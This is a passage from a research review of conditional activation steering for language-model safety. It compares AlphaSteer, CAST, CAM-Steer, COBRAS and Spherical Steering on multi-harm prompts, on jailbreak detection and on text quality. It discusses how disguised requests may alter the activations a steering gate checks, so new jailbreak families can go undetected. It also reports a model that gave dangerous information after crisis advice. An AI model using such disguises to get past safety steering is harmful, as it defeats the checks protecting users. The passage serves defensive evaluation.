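A method can also detect only one of two kinds of harm in a prompt. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a request involved both self-harm and violence. Under two baseline methods, the model began with supportive crisis advice but then gave dangerous information. On prompts with two to five categories of harm, Qwen3 responded safely to 83.3% without steering, 83.6% with AlphaSteer, 85.4% with CAST and 88.9% with CAM-Steer.

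Disguised requests are the hardest to assess, because the disguise may alter the activation that the steering condition checks. Good results on known attacks don't show that the condition will detect new ones. Probes that predict jailbreak success transferred poorly to attack methods missing from their training data, and a steering condition is a similar kind of detector. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak tests used directions constructed for seven attack families, so they are weak evidence about other families, and the researchers list failure to detect unseen kinds of harm as a risk. A stronger test would leave one family out when fitting both the condition and the steering vector, then report how often the condition triggers on that family.

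The support gate in COBRAS turns steering off for unfamiliar prompts, which is sensible when the aim is to make answers more truthful without harming mathematics. But if developers used the same gate to strengthen refusal, it could turn steering off for new jailbreaks, where the model's own training is most likely to fail. Turning steering on for all unfamiliar prompts would instead harm performance on unrelated tasks, as CAST's mathematics scores suggest.

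Whether steering breaks the text depends more on its strength and the model than on the gate. In the toxicity tests, Spherical Steering raised perplexity from 22 to 68 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 19 to 21 in Mistral-7B. With COBRAS, perplexity in the same Qwen model was only 24. Addition raised perplexity from 15 to 76 in Falcon-7B. When Bunin and colleagues used Spherical Steering to strengthen refusal, two models produced degenerate text despite its gate, so its success with truthfulness may not carry over to refusal.
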